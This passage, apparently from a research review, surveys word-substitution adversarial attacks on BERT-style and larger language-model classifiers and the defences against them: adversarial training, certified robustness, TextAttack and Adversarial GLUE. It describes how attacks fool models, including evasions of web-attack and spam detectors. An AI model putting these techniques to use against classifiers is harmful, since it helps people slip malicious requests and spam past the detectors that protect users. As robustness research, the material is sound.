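4. It inserts the replacement that moves the summary vector furthest in the chosen direction.

When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT this way, TextFooler's success rate fell to 34.54% on AG News and 59.52% on Yelp. Training took 160 and 108 hours, and they had to stop the Yelp run early. Accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by 1.7 and 1.4 points.

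Meng and colleagues also use the attack without any labels, before fine-tuning. They train BERT to give a text and its altered version similar vectors, by minimising

ℓ = −log [ exp(z · z′ / τ) / Σ_k exp(z · z_k / τ) ]

where z is the vector of the original, z′ that of the altered version, τ a constant, and the sum runs over z′ and the vectors of many unrelated texts. The loss falls as z moves closer to z′ and away from the others. They report that this makes BERT more robust to four attacks, and that combining it with adversarial training works better than adversarial training alone.

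### Training on shifted embeddings

Another kind of adversarial training never produces an altered text. It shifts the embeddings of the original words by small amounts, in whatever direction most confuses the model, and trains on the result. The aim is to find the parameters θ that solve

minimise_θ E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here X holds the embeddings of a text's words, y is its label, δ is the shift and ε is the longest shift allowed. The maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so the defender takes a few steps along the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ:

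δ ← Π[ δ + α g / ‖g‖ ]

Each step has length α, and Π shortens δ whenever δ grows longer than ε. The shifted embeddings usually match no real word, but computing them takes only a few gradients, and they don't depend on any particular attack or list of synonyms.

Two such methods are PGD-K, which came from image recognition, and FreeLB, a variant designed for language models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that the usual limit on the shift, an ε of about 0.01, is far too small. Such a short shift presumably never reaches the embedding of another word. With the usual limit, BERT trained with PGD-K kept 21.8% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler. Raising ε to 0.1 gave 43.6%, and removing the limit gave 45.2%. FreeLB also improved, from 30.5% to 45.8%, and accuracy on unaltered texts stayed around 95% throughout.

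Without ε, the number of steps limits how far the embeddings can move, since t steps of length α can move them at most tα. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD-K, then fell with more steps, possibly because the shifted text no longer resembled the original. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB without the ε limit.

### Eleven defences under the same conditions

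Defenders had mostly tested their methods against different attacks with different settings, so Li and colleagues compared eleven defences on BERT under the same rules. An attack could try at most 50 replacements per word and had to keep the sentence's similarity to the original at 0.84 or higher. It could change up to 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review. It could make at most 50 times as many queries as the text had words, or about 2,200 for an average news item. Attackers took synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and defenders took theirs from GloVe, an ordinary set of embeddings, so that no defender knew the attacker's list.

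For most of the defences, the table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and after two of the three attacks. DNE and ASCC train on the region of embedding space between a word and its synonyms. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's scores over many random variants of the text.

| Defence | AG News: unaltered (%) | TextFooler (%) | BERT-Attack (%) | IMDB: unaltered (%) | TextFooler (%) | BERT-Attack (%) |
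|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on attack outputs | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
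| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

FreeLB++ comes first in three of the four comparisons, but six of the other ten defences do better against BERT-Attack on AG News. It also slightly improves accuracy on unaltered texts. An independent test would be useful because the benchmark paper itself proposed FreeLB++.

Training on attack outputs was the second-best defence against TextFooler on AG News but was nearly useless against BERT-Attack on IMDB. It also relied on advance knowledge of the attack, an advantage that a real defender may lack.

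Even with the best defence, BERT was wrong on about half of the attacked texts. Some of those errors are probably due to the attacks rather than to a weakness in BERT, because these limits still allow many replacements that change the meaning. The benchmark can be used to rank defences, but not to measure how close any of them comes to the best possible score.

### Random near-synonyms, twice

Hauser and colleagues wanted a defence that needed little compute and would also support their claim that most successful attacks use invalid replacements. They reasoned that if BERT fails mainly because the attacks insert odd words, training it on similarly odd words should prevent many of the failures.

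For each batch of training texts, this defence uses gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most, leaving out stop words. It replaces each one with a random word whose counter-fitted similarity to it is above 0.5, and trains the model on the originals and the altered copies together. Attacks tend to pick poor matches, so the defence favours less similar words by making each candidate's probability proportional to one minus its similarity. If three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, so their probabilities are 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%.

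A second step runs when the classifier is in use. The defender makes eight copies of each incoming text and replaces a random 40% of the words in each, again sparing stop words. The defender then adds up the model's raw scores for each label across the copies and predicts the label with the highest total. A successful attack depends on a few chosen words, and the random replacements remove some of them from most copies.

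| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy on unaltered texts (%) | TextFooler's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | none | 94.57 | 84.99 |
| AG News | training step | 94.82 | 52.37 |
| AG News | both steps | 93.84 | 3.93 |
| AG News | second step only | 87.89 | 10.32 |
| Yelp | none | 97.31 | 90.47 |
| Yelp | training step | 97.10 | 29.79 |
| Yelp | both steps | 96.59 | 4.37 |
| Yelp | second step only | 94.50 | 6.07 |

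The training step took five and a half hours on AG News and nine on Yelp. On Yelp, it worked better than either kind of adversarial training that Hauser and colleagues tried. On AG News, training on fresh attacks worked better but took about 29 times as long.

These results fit their argument that unfamiliar words cause many of the failures, but they don't show that the failures were harmless. A model that can learn to classify a clumsy review correctly had a weakness beforehand, at least where the clumsy version should still get the same label. Hauser and colleagues also admit that a text with 40% of its words randomly replaced may not be a valid input, but defend the choice by saying that the attacks have the same freedom.

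### What remains when the attacker sees the whole system

The figures for the second step come from an easier test than those for the first. TextFooler attacked the model alone, and Hauser and colleagues then applied the random replacement to its finished texts and counted how many predictions returned to the right label. A real attacker would query the whole system, including the replacement step, and keep searching until it gave a wrong answer. TextFooler's texts usually only just cross the boundary between labels, so it is unsurprising that random changes push most of them back. Hauser and colleagues say that attacking the whole system would probably still be hard, because randomness makes it difficult to tell which words matter, but they left testing this to others.

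The benchmark by Li and colleagues gives a rough answer, because SAFER works much like the second step and their attackers queried it as a whole. TextFooler succeeded on 66.1% of news items with SAFER, compared with 79.6% without a defence. When SAFER used the attacker's synonym list, the success rate was 50.3%. The two defences differ in training and in how many words they replace, but both SAFER rates are so far above 3.93% that the low figure is probably due in large part to the attacker not seeing the second step.

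SAFER's measured accuracy also depends on how it combines the predictions for its random copies of a text. Li and colleagues had it average the raw scores. When it instead used a majority vote, counting the label predicted for each copy, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. This gain probably comes mostly from depriving the attack of useful confidence scores, rather than from classifying altered texts better. Almost all the copies of an ordinary text get the same label, so the reported confidence is near 100%. If no single replacement for a word lowers it, TextFooler leaves that word unchanged. An attack designed to work without confidence scores might do much better, so Li and colleagues recommend averaging when testing a defence.

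This may help explain why published results for SAFER differ so widely. Bao and colleagues report that it kept 88.1% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, while Li and colleagues report 39.5%.

The attacker can also use words that the defender did not plan for. Hauser and colleagues always gave the defence the same similarity threshold as the attack, and added that threshold to PWWS and BERT-Attack before testing against them. They did not test the defence against the original BERT-Attack, most of whose successful replacements fall below the threshold. In the benchmark, three defences that rely on synonym lists all did worse when the attacker's list was different. These are their accuracies on AG News under TextFooler:

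| Defence | Same list as the attacker (%) | Different list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 |

The lists in this test still overlapped a good deal. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms.

### Rare words as a warning sign

Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, and some defences use this pattern. Bao and colleagues build on a finding by Mozes and colleagues that models handle frequent words better than their rarer synonyms. Their method, ADFAR, adds a second output to BERT and trains it to recognise texts altered by TextFooler. When it flags a text, the system replaces the rare words and some randomly chosen others with close, more common synonyms, then classifies the text again. Unflagged texts are left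 unchanged, so accuracy on ordinary input barely falls. Under TextFooler, BERT with ADFAR kept 66.0% accuracy on MR and 89.2% on IMDB. The pattern is much weaker for other attacks. Hauser and colleagues found that in Yelp reviews, the typical word TextFooler removed appeared 4,240 times in the training data, while the typical word it inserted appeared 19 times. For BERT-Attack, the figures were 4,521 and 3,398, so a frequency check would be of little use against it.

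### Proofs that cover every permitted substitution

All the results so far depend on which attack the researchers ran, and a better search might have found more errors. Testing every combination of substitutions is impossible, because a 20-word text with ten choices for each word has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years.

Certified robustness replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that no permitted combination of substitutions changes the model's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. No attack limited to the permitted words can push accuracy on the test set below that figure.

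In 2019, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*) and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*) adapted interval bound propagation to text. This method tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, rather than a single value.

Suppose the permitted replacements for "moving" are "touching" and "stirring", and each word has an embedding of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The classifier computes the margin 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and predicts "positive" when the margin is above zero.

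| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| touching | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| stirring | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Across the three words, x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. To find the lowest possible margin, take the lowest value of each number with a positive weight and the highest value of each number with a negative weight:

2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.7

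This is above zero, so none of the three words can change the prediction. In a longer text, each word has its own pair of intervals, and the computation grows with the number of words rather than the number of combinations.

The bound of 0.7 is lower than any of the real margins, because it combines the x₁ of "stirring" with the x₂ of "touching", and no word has both. If the constant in the margin were 0.2 instead of 1, the lowest real margin would be 0.1 but the bound would be −0.1. The proof would then fail, even though no permitted word would change the prediction.

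Each layer of a deep network computes its intervals from those of the previous layer, so excess width builds up. Jia and colleagues found that the bounds become much tighter when training minimises the highest loss that the intervals allow. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not get a usable result for BERT, because the width of the intervals grows exponentially with the number of layers. Li and colleagues list one interval method for transformers but don't test it in their benchmark.

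Training for tight bounds also lowers accuracy on unaltered text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that interval training lowered the accuracy of a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, from 89.1% to 77.6% on unaltered IMDB reviews. Under PWWS, the genetic attack and a third attack, SememePSO, the interval-trained model's accuracy was between 67.5% and 67.8%, compared with less than 2% for the ordinary model.

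### Proofs by random sampling

The other main approach, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier because it uses only the network's outputs. The defender classifies many random variants of a text and takes the most common label. The proof then shows that changing a few words can't alter the mix of variants enough to change that label.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes the variants by replacing words with random synonyms. If an attacker replaces "moving" with "touching", the defender draws replacements from the synonyms of "touching" instead of those of "moving". When the two lists are the same size and share nine of their ten words, each shared word is as likely to be drawn as before, so that swap can shift at most 10% of the vote, though several swaps can shift more.

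The guarantee therefore requires lists that overlap heavily, and long chains of overlapping lists connect words that are barely related. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* attributes a loss of ordinary accuracy to these connections. In one test, ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as SAFER's robustness increased. The paper's method, CISS, reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, about seven points above the next best method on each.

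RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, hides random words instead of replacing them. Its guarantee rests on the fact that a changed word has no effect on a variant in which it is hidden. If a text has n words, each variant leaves k of them visible, and the attacker changes d, the share of variants that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The vote for any label can change by at most Δ.

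Suppose each variant of a 20-word review hides 90% of the words, leaving two visible, and the correct label wins 80% of the vote.

| Words changed | Variants affected (%) | Lowest possible vote for the correct label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 60.5 |
| 3 | 28.4 | 51.6 |
| 4 | 36.8 | 43.2 |

The prediction is safe against any three word changes, whatever the new words are, so the defender doesn't need a synonym list. In practice, the defender estimates the 80% from a sample of variants, so the proof holds with a stated confidence rather than certainty.

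The classifier has to label a review from only two of its words, which is difficult. Hiding fewer words makes this easier but soon destroys the guarantee. If only one word in 20 is hidden, a single changed word is visible in 95% of the variants, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that the label would survive the change.

Yet in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, when RanMASK counted votes, it did better against TextFooler on AG News by hiding 5% of the words (68.6%) than by hiding 90% (47.9%). When it averaged raw scores instead, the 5% version did worse (21.5% versus 37.9%). The 5% version's success therefore seems to come mostly from hiding information from the attacker, which does not guarantee robustness as a proof would.

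### S-GBT and the word "certified"

A more recent line of work bounds how steeply the output can change. Bouri and Saoud compute, for each input number j, the largest slope M_j that the output can have anywhere in the permitted range. If an attack shifts the inputs by δ_j, the output can change by at most

Σ_j M_j |δ_j|

The method adds the sum of all the slopes to the training loss, which trains the model to change its output less sharply when its input changes. This is much faster than interval training. For a BiLSTM on IMDB, one pass through the training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

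Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their bound adds a term for curvature, in which T_jk is the largest second derivative for inputs j and k:

Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

For the same model, this certificate is never tighter than the old one, though they describe it as tighter. The first sum is already a valid bound without the second, and the second can't be negative. Any benefit must come from training the model to have less curvature.

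S-GBT covers BiLSTMs and convolutional networks, not transformers. For BiLSTMs, it computes the bound only for the last step in each direction, and that bound alone doesn't limit how much changing an early word can affect the label.

According to the abstract, S-GBT improves "certified robust accuracy" by up to 23.4 points, to 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset with ten topics. The 90.7% can't be certified accuracy in the usual sense, because the same network labels only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly. It is the network's accuracy under one attack, SememePSO, on 1,000 texts that it had classified correctly before the attack. The earlier method's 67.3% comes from a paper that describes its test texts as a random sample, which would include texts the model got wrong without any attack.

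Multiplying S-GBT's figures by its accuracy on unaltered texts puts the two methods on roughly the same footing. These are the results under SememePSO:

| Dataset and model | S-GBT, unaltered texts (%) | S-GBT under attack, as reported (%) | S-GBT under attack, share of all texts (%) | Earlier method under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 | 84.3 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
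| Yahoo!, convolutional | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 | 67.3 |
| Yahoo!, BiLSTM | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 | 68.6 |

By this measure, S-GBT does worse than the earlier method in every row, as it does under PWWS and the genetic attack. It also loses more accuracy on unaltered text. On unaltered IMDB reviews, the convolutional network's accuracy is 79.4% with S-GBT, 90.2% with the earlier method and 89.7% with no defence. Bouri and colleagues give no training times.

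Bouri and Saoud report that the earlier method, used with BERT, reaches 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 92.1% on unaltered reviews. However, they used BERT to supply the input vectors for a smaller network, and derived their bounds only for networks of the smaller kind. The bounds limit how the label responds to changes in BERT's output, but not how much that output changes when a word does. The 90.6% is therefore a test result against one standard attack, like those in the benchmark, and not a proof about BERT.

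### Changes that the proofs do not cover

Interval bounds and SAFER protect only against words on a list that the defender chose, and an attacker can use others. RanMASK covers any replacement word, but only a limited number of replacements. None of these proofs covers the insertions made by BAE and CLARE, or a paraphrase that rewrites the whole sentence, because they all compare texts of the same length, word by word. Bouri and Saoud acknowledge this limit in their own method. They also describe an interval method called ARC, which lets the defender specify a wider range of edits, but say it works well for at most two substitutions.

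A longer list protects against more substitutions, but it can also include words that ought to change the prediction. Bouri and Saoud permit a word's eight nearest neighbours in GloVe, within a set distance. Unlike counter-fitted embeddings, GloVe is not designed to push antonyms apart. If "good" and "bad" are on the same list, a model can pass the test only by ignoring the difference between them. This may partly explain why certified models do worse on ordinary text.

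In NLI, even a sensible list can cause this problem. The earlier swap of "girl" for "kid" changes the correct answer, so a proof that the model's answer stays the same would also prove that one of its two answers is wrong.

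## Measuring robustness with these attacks, from TextAttack to current models

Proofs cover only some models and some kinds of change, so most published robustness figures come from running an attack and counting the errors. Such a figure depends on the attack's settings as well as the model. The library *TextAttack* lets researchers change one setting at a time, because it builds every attack from four parts. In TextFooler, they are:

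- the goal, which is any wrong label
- the transformation, which swaps a word for one of its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings
- the constraints, which are minimum word and sentence similarities, a part-of-speech check and a ban on changing stop words
- the search, which takes the words in order of importance and keeps the most damaging swap for each.

The parts of an attack are interchangeable. Replacing TextFooler's transformation with BERT's predictions gives something close to BAE, and changing its goal turns it into an attack on a translation model. TextAttack's first release included 16 published attacks in this form and 82 trained models to run them on.

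To compare two search methods fairly, a researcher keeps the other three parts of the attack the same, as Morris and colleagues did when they compared TextFooler's search with a genetic search. Comparing two of the library's ready-made attacks, such as BERT-Attack and BAE, doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because each attack has its own constraints.

Rebuilding an attack doesn't reproduce its original results exactly either. These are success rates against BERT-base:

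| Attack | Dataset | Originally reported (%) | In TextAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR | 86.7 | 88.7 |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| TextFooler | AG News | 86.7 | 79.5 |
| BAE | MR | 48.3 | 61.5 |
| SememePSO | SNLI | 78.9 | 91.8 |

Some of the differences have known causes. For example, the library's SememePSO has a larger synonym list than the original. The IMDB figure is also based on only 100 reviews, because the slowest attacks in the comparison take more than four days to process 1,000.

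Different measures of robustness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attack. TextAttack's developers trained an LSTM on TextFooler's outputs and then tested it against an attack that adds typing errors. The retrained model seemed weaker than the ordinary LSTM when judged by accuracy under attack, which was 52.6% compared with 59.0%. But it seemed stronger when judged by the attack's success rate, since the typing errors fooled it on only 15% of the texts it had classified correctly, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. The measures disagree because the training had also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered texts from 77.3% to 61.9%.

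### Two reports on one model

Two teams could test the same sentiment classifier on the same 1,000 reviews. Both could use TextFooler's goal, transformation and search, and differ only in the minimum word similarity they accept.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum word similarity | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 900 |
| Successful attacks | 810 | 90 |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 10% |
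| After-attack accuracy | 9% | 81% |

Team A would call the classifier fragile and Team B would call it robust. The gap is realistic because stricter filters cut TextFooler's success rate on MR from 86.6% to 10.6%.

Now suppose both teams ask people to label the altered reviews, and the original label still fits 600 of Team A's 810 and 85 of Team B's 90. The classifier has then made real errors on at least 600 of the 900 reviews, or 67%. Team A's figure was too high, but Team B's was much further off, because its strict limit also excluded hundreds of changes that didn't change the correct label. The true rate could be higher than 67%, because a longer search might have found a valid attack on some of the other 300 reviews.

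### Adversarial GLUE

People can't check labels every time someone runs an attack. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did the checking once and turned the surviving texts into a fixed test set. They started from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. One is sentiment (SST-2), one is spotting duplicate questions, and three are forms of NLI. They built most of the set in four steps:

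1. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models that vote together. The attacks included TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO and TextBugger, which inserts typos such as "fo01ish".
2. They kept only the altered texts that fooled all three targets, and dropped any word-level attack that had changed more than 15% of the words.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. To qualify, a worker had to label at least 85% of a trial batch correctly.
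4. They kept a text if at least four of the five workers agreed and the majority chose the original label.

Few texts survived, and when only those count as successes, TextFooler's average success rate against the three models falls from 95.4% to 9.0% on SST-2 and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MultiNLI.

According to the abstract, around 90% of the attacks' texts either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support this. Wang and colleagues say that the automatic filters in step 2 removed 60–80% of the texts, before anyone had read them. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed with each other and 20–30% because the workers chose a different label. Taking the middle of each range, 1,000 successful attacks would shrink as follows:

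| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Too many changes, or failed to fool all three models | 700 | 300 |
| Workers disagreed | 105 | 195 |
| Workers agreed on a new label | 75 | 120 |

People rejected 180 of the 300 texts they saw, but only 75 of the rejected texts had clearly acquired a new label. That is a quarter of all the texts they read, which is serious but far below 90%.

The one-quarter figure doesn't represent attacks in general either, because the 300 weren't a random sample. The limit on changed words removed many of the worst texts. The requirement to fool three models had the opposite effect, because a substitution that really changes the correct label is likely to change every good model's prediction.

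The finished test set has 4,978 examples, and only about a quarter come from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO. The rest include typos, reworded sentences, questions written by people, and reviews or hypotheses with a distraction added, such as a random web address or "and true is true" repeated five times. These distractions work much like hand-written universal triggers. Wang and colleagues considered the distractions valid by construction, so they didn't send them to the crowd workers.

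The table gives average scores for the large version of each model. The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Model | GLUE (%) | Adversarial GLUE (%) | TextFooler's texts (%) | Added distractions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 24.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 41.9 |
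| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 42.2 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 49.1 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 47.2 |

All six models did worse on the distractions than on TextFooler's texts. This is good evidence that the models made real errors, because adding a web address to the end of a review does not change its sentiment.

Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy, which averages between 85% and 92% depending on the task. That figure is a poor measure of how hard the texts are for people. They compared one worker's answer with the majority's, using only texts on which at least four of the five workers agreed, so a worker picked at random would match the majority at least 80% of the time, however hard the texts were.

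### Old attacks and new models

BERT scored below random guessing on every task in Adversarial GLUE because step 2 selected texts that BERT and RoBERTa got wrong. The versions in the table come from separate training runs, but they share most of the original models' weaknesses. Step 2 did not target newer models, so a newer model's score is the percentage it gets right of the texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa in 2021. This is different from its accuracy when somebody attacks it directly.

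BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool WordCNN, but only 13.6% when TextFooler attacked BERT directly. A fixed test set built on WordCNN would therefore have greatly overstated BERT's robustness.

Adversarial GLUE should mislead less than that, because its texts had to fool three models and are more likely to exploit weaknesses that many models share. ELECTRA's low score supports this, since Wang and colleagues didn't use ELECTRA to select texts. But they didn't use T5, ALBERT or DeBERTa either, and those models have the three highest scores. The table alone can't show how much of their lead comes from robustness and how much comes from the texts not having been selected to fool them.

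A defence's results can also differ between fixed and fresh attacks. FreeLB, which trains on shifted embeddings, raised RoBERTa's average on Adversarial GLUE by only 0.3 points and lowered its score on TextFooler's texts from 56.5% to 52.0%. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where TextFooler attacked each defended model anew, FreeLB made BERT clearly more robust. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and training settings differ.

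A fixed set also becomes less reliable over time. Wang and colleagues keep the test labels hidden, but they published a smaller development set, and later models may have been trained on it. Still, a fixed set lets every model be tested on the same texts, with labels that people have checked. A fresh attack gives a better idea of what an attacker could do, but it produces new texts each time, and people must check at least a sample of those too.

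### Larger language models

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama, OPT and T5 models on five text classification tasks. These three model families were first released between 2019 and 2023. The researchers compared models of different sizes, designs and fine-tuning methods, and found weaknesses in all three families. Their attack is close to white-box, so an outsider could not run it on a model whose parameters are private.

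Whether larger models resist attacks better seems to depend on the task. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) applied Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the gradient-guided token search, to Pythia, a 2023 family of models in many sizes. It measured how quickly the attack's success rate rose with the attacker's computing power. For example, if ten times the computing power raises the success rate from 10% to 40% on a small model but only from 10% to 20% on a large one, the attacker gains less from extra computing power on the large one.

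By this measure, larger Pythia models were generally harder to attack when classifying IMDB reviews and spam. Size made practically no difference on two other tasks, Password Match and Word Length. The measure is a slope, so a large model can do well on it and still be easy to fool at a given budget. The attack also isn't limited to near-synonyms, so the results may not carry over to word substitution.

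Further training can also change a model's robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) examined classifiers on Hugging Face. Fine-tuning BERT-type models raised the attack success rate by an average of 12.60%, while ELECTRA-type models tended to become more robust. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded classifier therefore can't assume that its published robustness figure still applies.

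Newer studies don't always test newer or larger models. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on BERT-base (110 million parameters), RoBERTa-base (125 million) and Flan-T5 (250 million). Flan-T5, the newest of the three, dates from 2022. None of the studies covered here, including those from 2026, uses word substitution on a current frontier model. The closest results come from testing universal phrases against language models used as graders, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

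Cost may be one reason. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per review to attack BERT on IMDB, and at that rate, attacking a commercial model on 1,000 reviews would take over a million paid requests. If the service returns only a label, the attacker also has to use a different search, and the result is no longer comparable with the published figures for BERT.

### Web requests, Bangla reviews and an evolutionary search

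Researchers also use these attacks to test classifiers for specific tasks. *WADBERT*, from January 2026, describes a detector that labels web requests as harmless or malicious, with an accuracy of about 99.7% on the CSIC2010 dataset and 99.4% on SR-BH2020. The table shows its accuracy under five attacks. A2T-MLM is a white-box attack that ranks words by their gradients and takes replacements from a masked language model.

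| Attack | CSIC2010: accuracy (%) | Text changed (%) | Queries | SR-BH2020: accuracy (%) | Text changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83.92 | 7.1 | 52 | 80.81 | 2.0 | 96 |
| BERT-Attack | 83.13 | 8.3 | 108 | 72.96 | 2.7 | 178 |
| BAE (replacement only) | 79.03 | 8.3 | 19 | 76.57 | 2.5 | 139 |
| CLARE | 75.31 | 36.8 | 21 | 68.19 | 28.5 | 150 |
| A2T-MLM | 64.71 | 10.8 | 7 | 63.23 | 4.4 | 57 |

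An accuracy between 63.23% and 83.92% is far higher than the 10% or so that TextFooler leaves BERT on film reviews, but the difference could come from the dataset, because *WADBERT* doesn't report the same attacks on any rival detector. The altered requests may also no longer work. One malicious request in its data contains `alert("paros")`, which makes the victim's browser open a message box. If an attack replaced "alert" with "warning", the command would probably fail, and "harmless" might then be the correct label.

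The results also combine two kinds of error. An intruder wants a malicious request to pass as harmless but gains little from making a harmless one look malicious. A separate success rate for malicious requests would be more useful, as would a check that each altered request still works.

A simpler test in the same paper has clearer labels, because reversing the order of a request's parameters normally leaves its effect unchanged. The reversal lowered the F1 of six rival detectors by 2.5 to 11.4 points but did not change WADBERT's. WADBERT's design ignores parameter order, so its answer provably stays the same under this kind of change.

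Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, tested five Bangla sentiment classifiers. They retrained each model on altered texts and then measured how often five attacks still succeeded. BAE's success rate was 54.2% and TextFooler's was 32.1%, averaged over the models and four datasets. MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, was the most robust. BAE succeeded against it 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for BanglishBERT, a model trained specifically on Bangla.

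All of these rates come from models that had already been retrained. Ahmed and colleagues say they are still running the same test on the original models, so nobody can yet tell how much the retraining helped. They show that training on all types of attack together works slightly better than training on one type, with BAE succeeding 51.7% of the time instead of 56.2%. They used one random seed and no human judges. To check whether the attacks preserved meaning, they used only a sentence similarity score, which they say can be too generous for very short texts.

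One of their own attacks shows how much the missing comparison matters. The attack, which replaces single words using a masked language model, fooled the retrained models only 0.2% of the time. In an earlier test on one ordinary BanglaBERT classifier, it had succeeded on 26–31% of texts. Either the retraining almost eliminated the attack's effect or the two tests differed in some other way. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the attack's weak choice of replacements, but that doesn't explain the higher rate in the earlier test.

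*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* describes GAversary, the genetic search from June 2026, and compares it with BAE and with A2T, the version of the gradient-ranking attack that takes synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts was 84.24% for MR and 95.14% for AG News.

| Attack | MR: accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries | AG News: accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
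|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.76 | 12.0 | 18 | 82.86 | 7.7 | 27 |
| BAE | 36.49 | 13.7 | 63 | 81.55 | 7.3 | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.51 | 20.7 | 133 | 73.17 | 12.3 | 218 |

GAversary did the most damage, but it was also the least constrained. It has no limit on similarity or part of speech, and it changes about four words in a 20-word review, while BAE changes fewer than three. The comparison therefore can't show that the genetic search itself is better. Testing that would require running all three searches under the same constraints, which would be easy because GAversary's developers built it in TextAttack.

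They recommend GAversary for testing systems in finance, law and medicine, where they think it is worth finding every weakness even if the altered texts are unrealistic. But in these fields a changed detail can change the right answer. They report that all three attacks replaced names, such as Melbourne with another Australian city. This rarely affects a news item's topic, but it could matter a great deal in a contract.

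At the other extreme, a test may have what TextAttack calls a transformation but no search. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) gave a DistilBERT spam filter a handful of spam messages with preset changes, such as "netw0rk cust0mer", extra spaces and "Thanks for your time." at the end. The filter caught all of them. This shows how the filter copes with a few typical disguises, but an attacker who kept trying variants might still get through, and Hummel and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

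### What to report alongside the score

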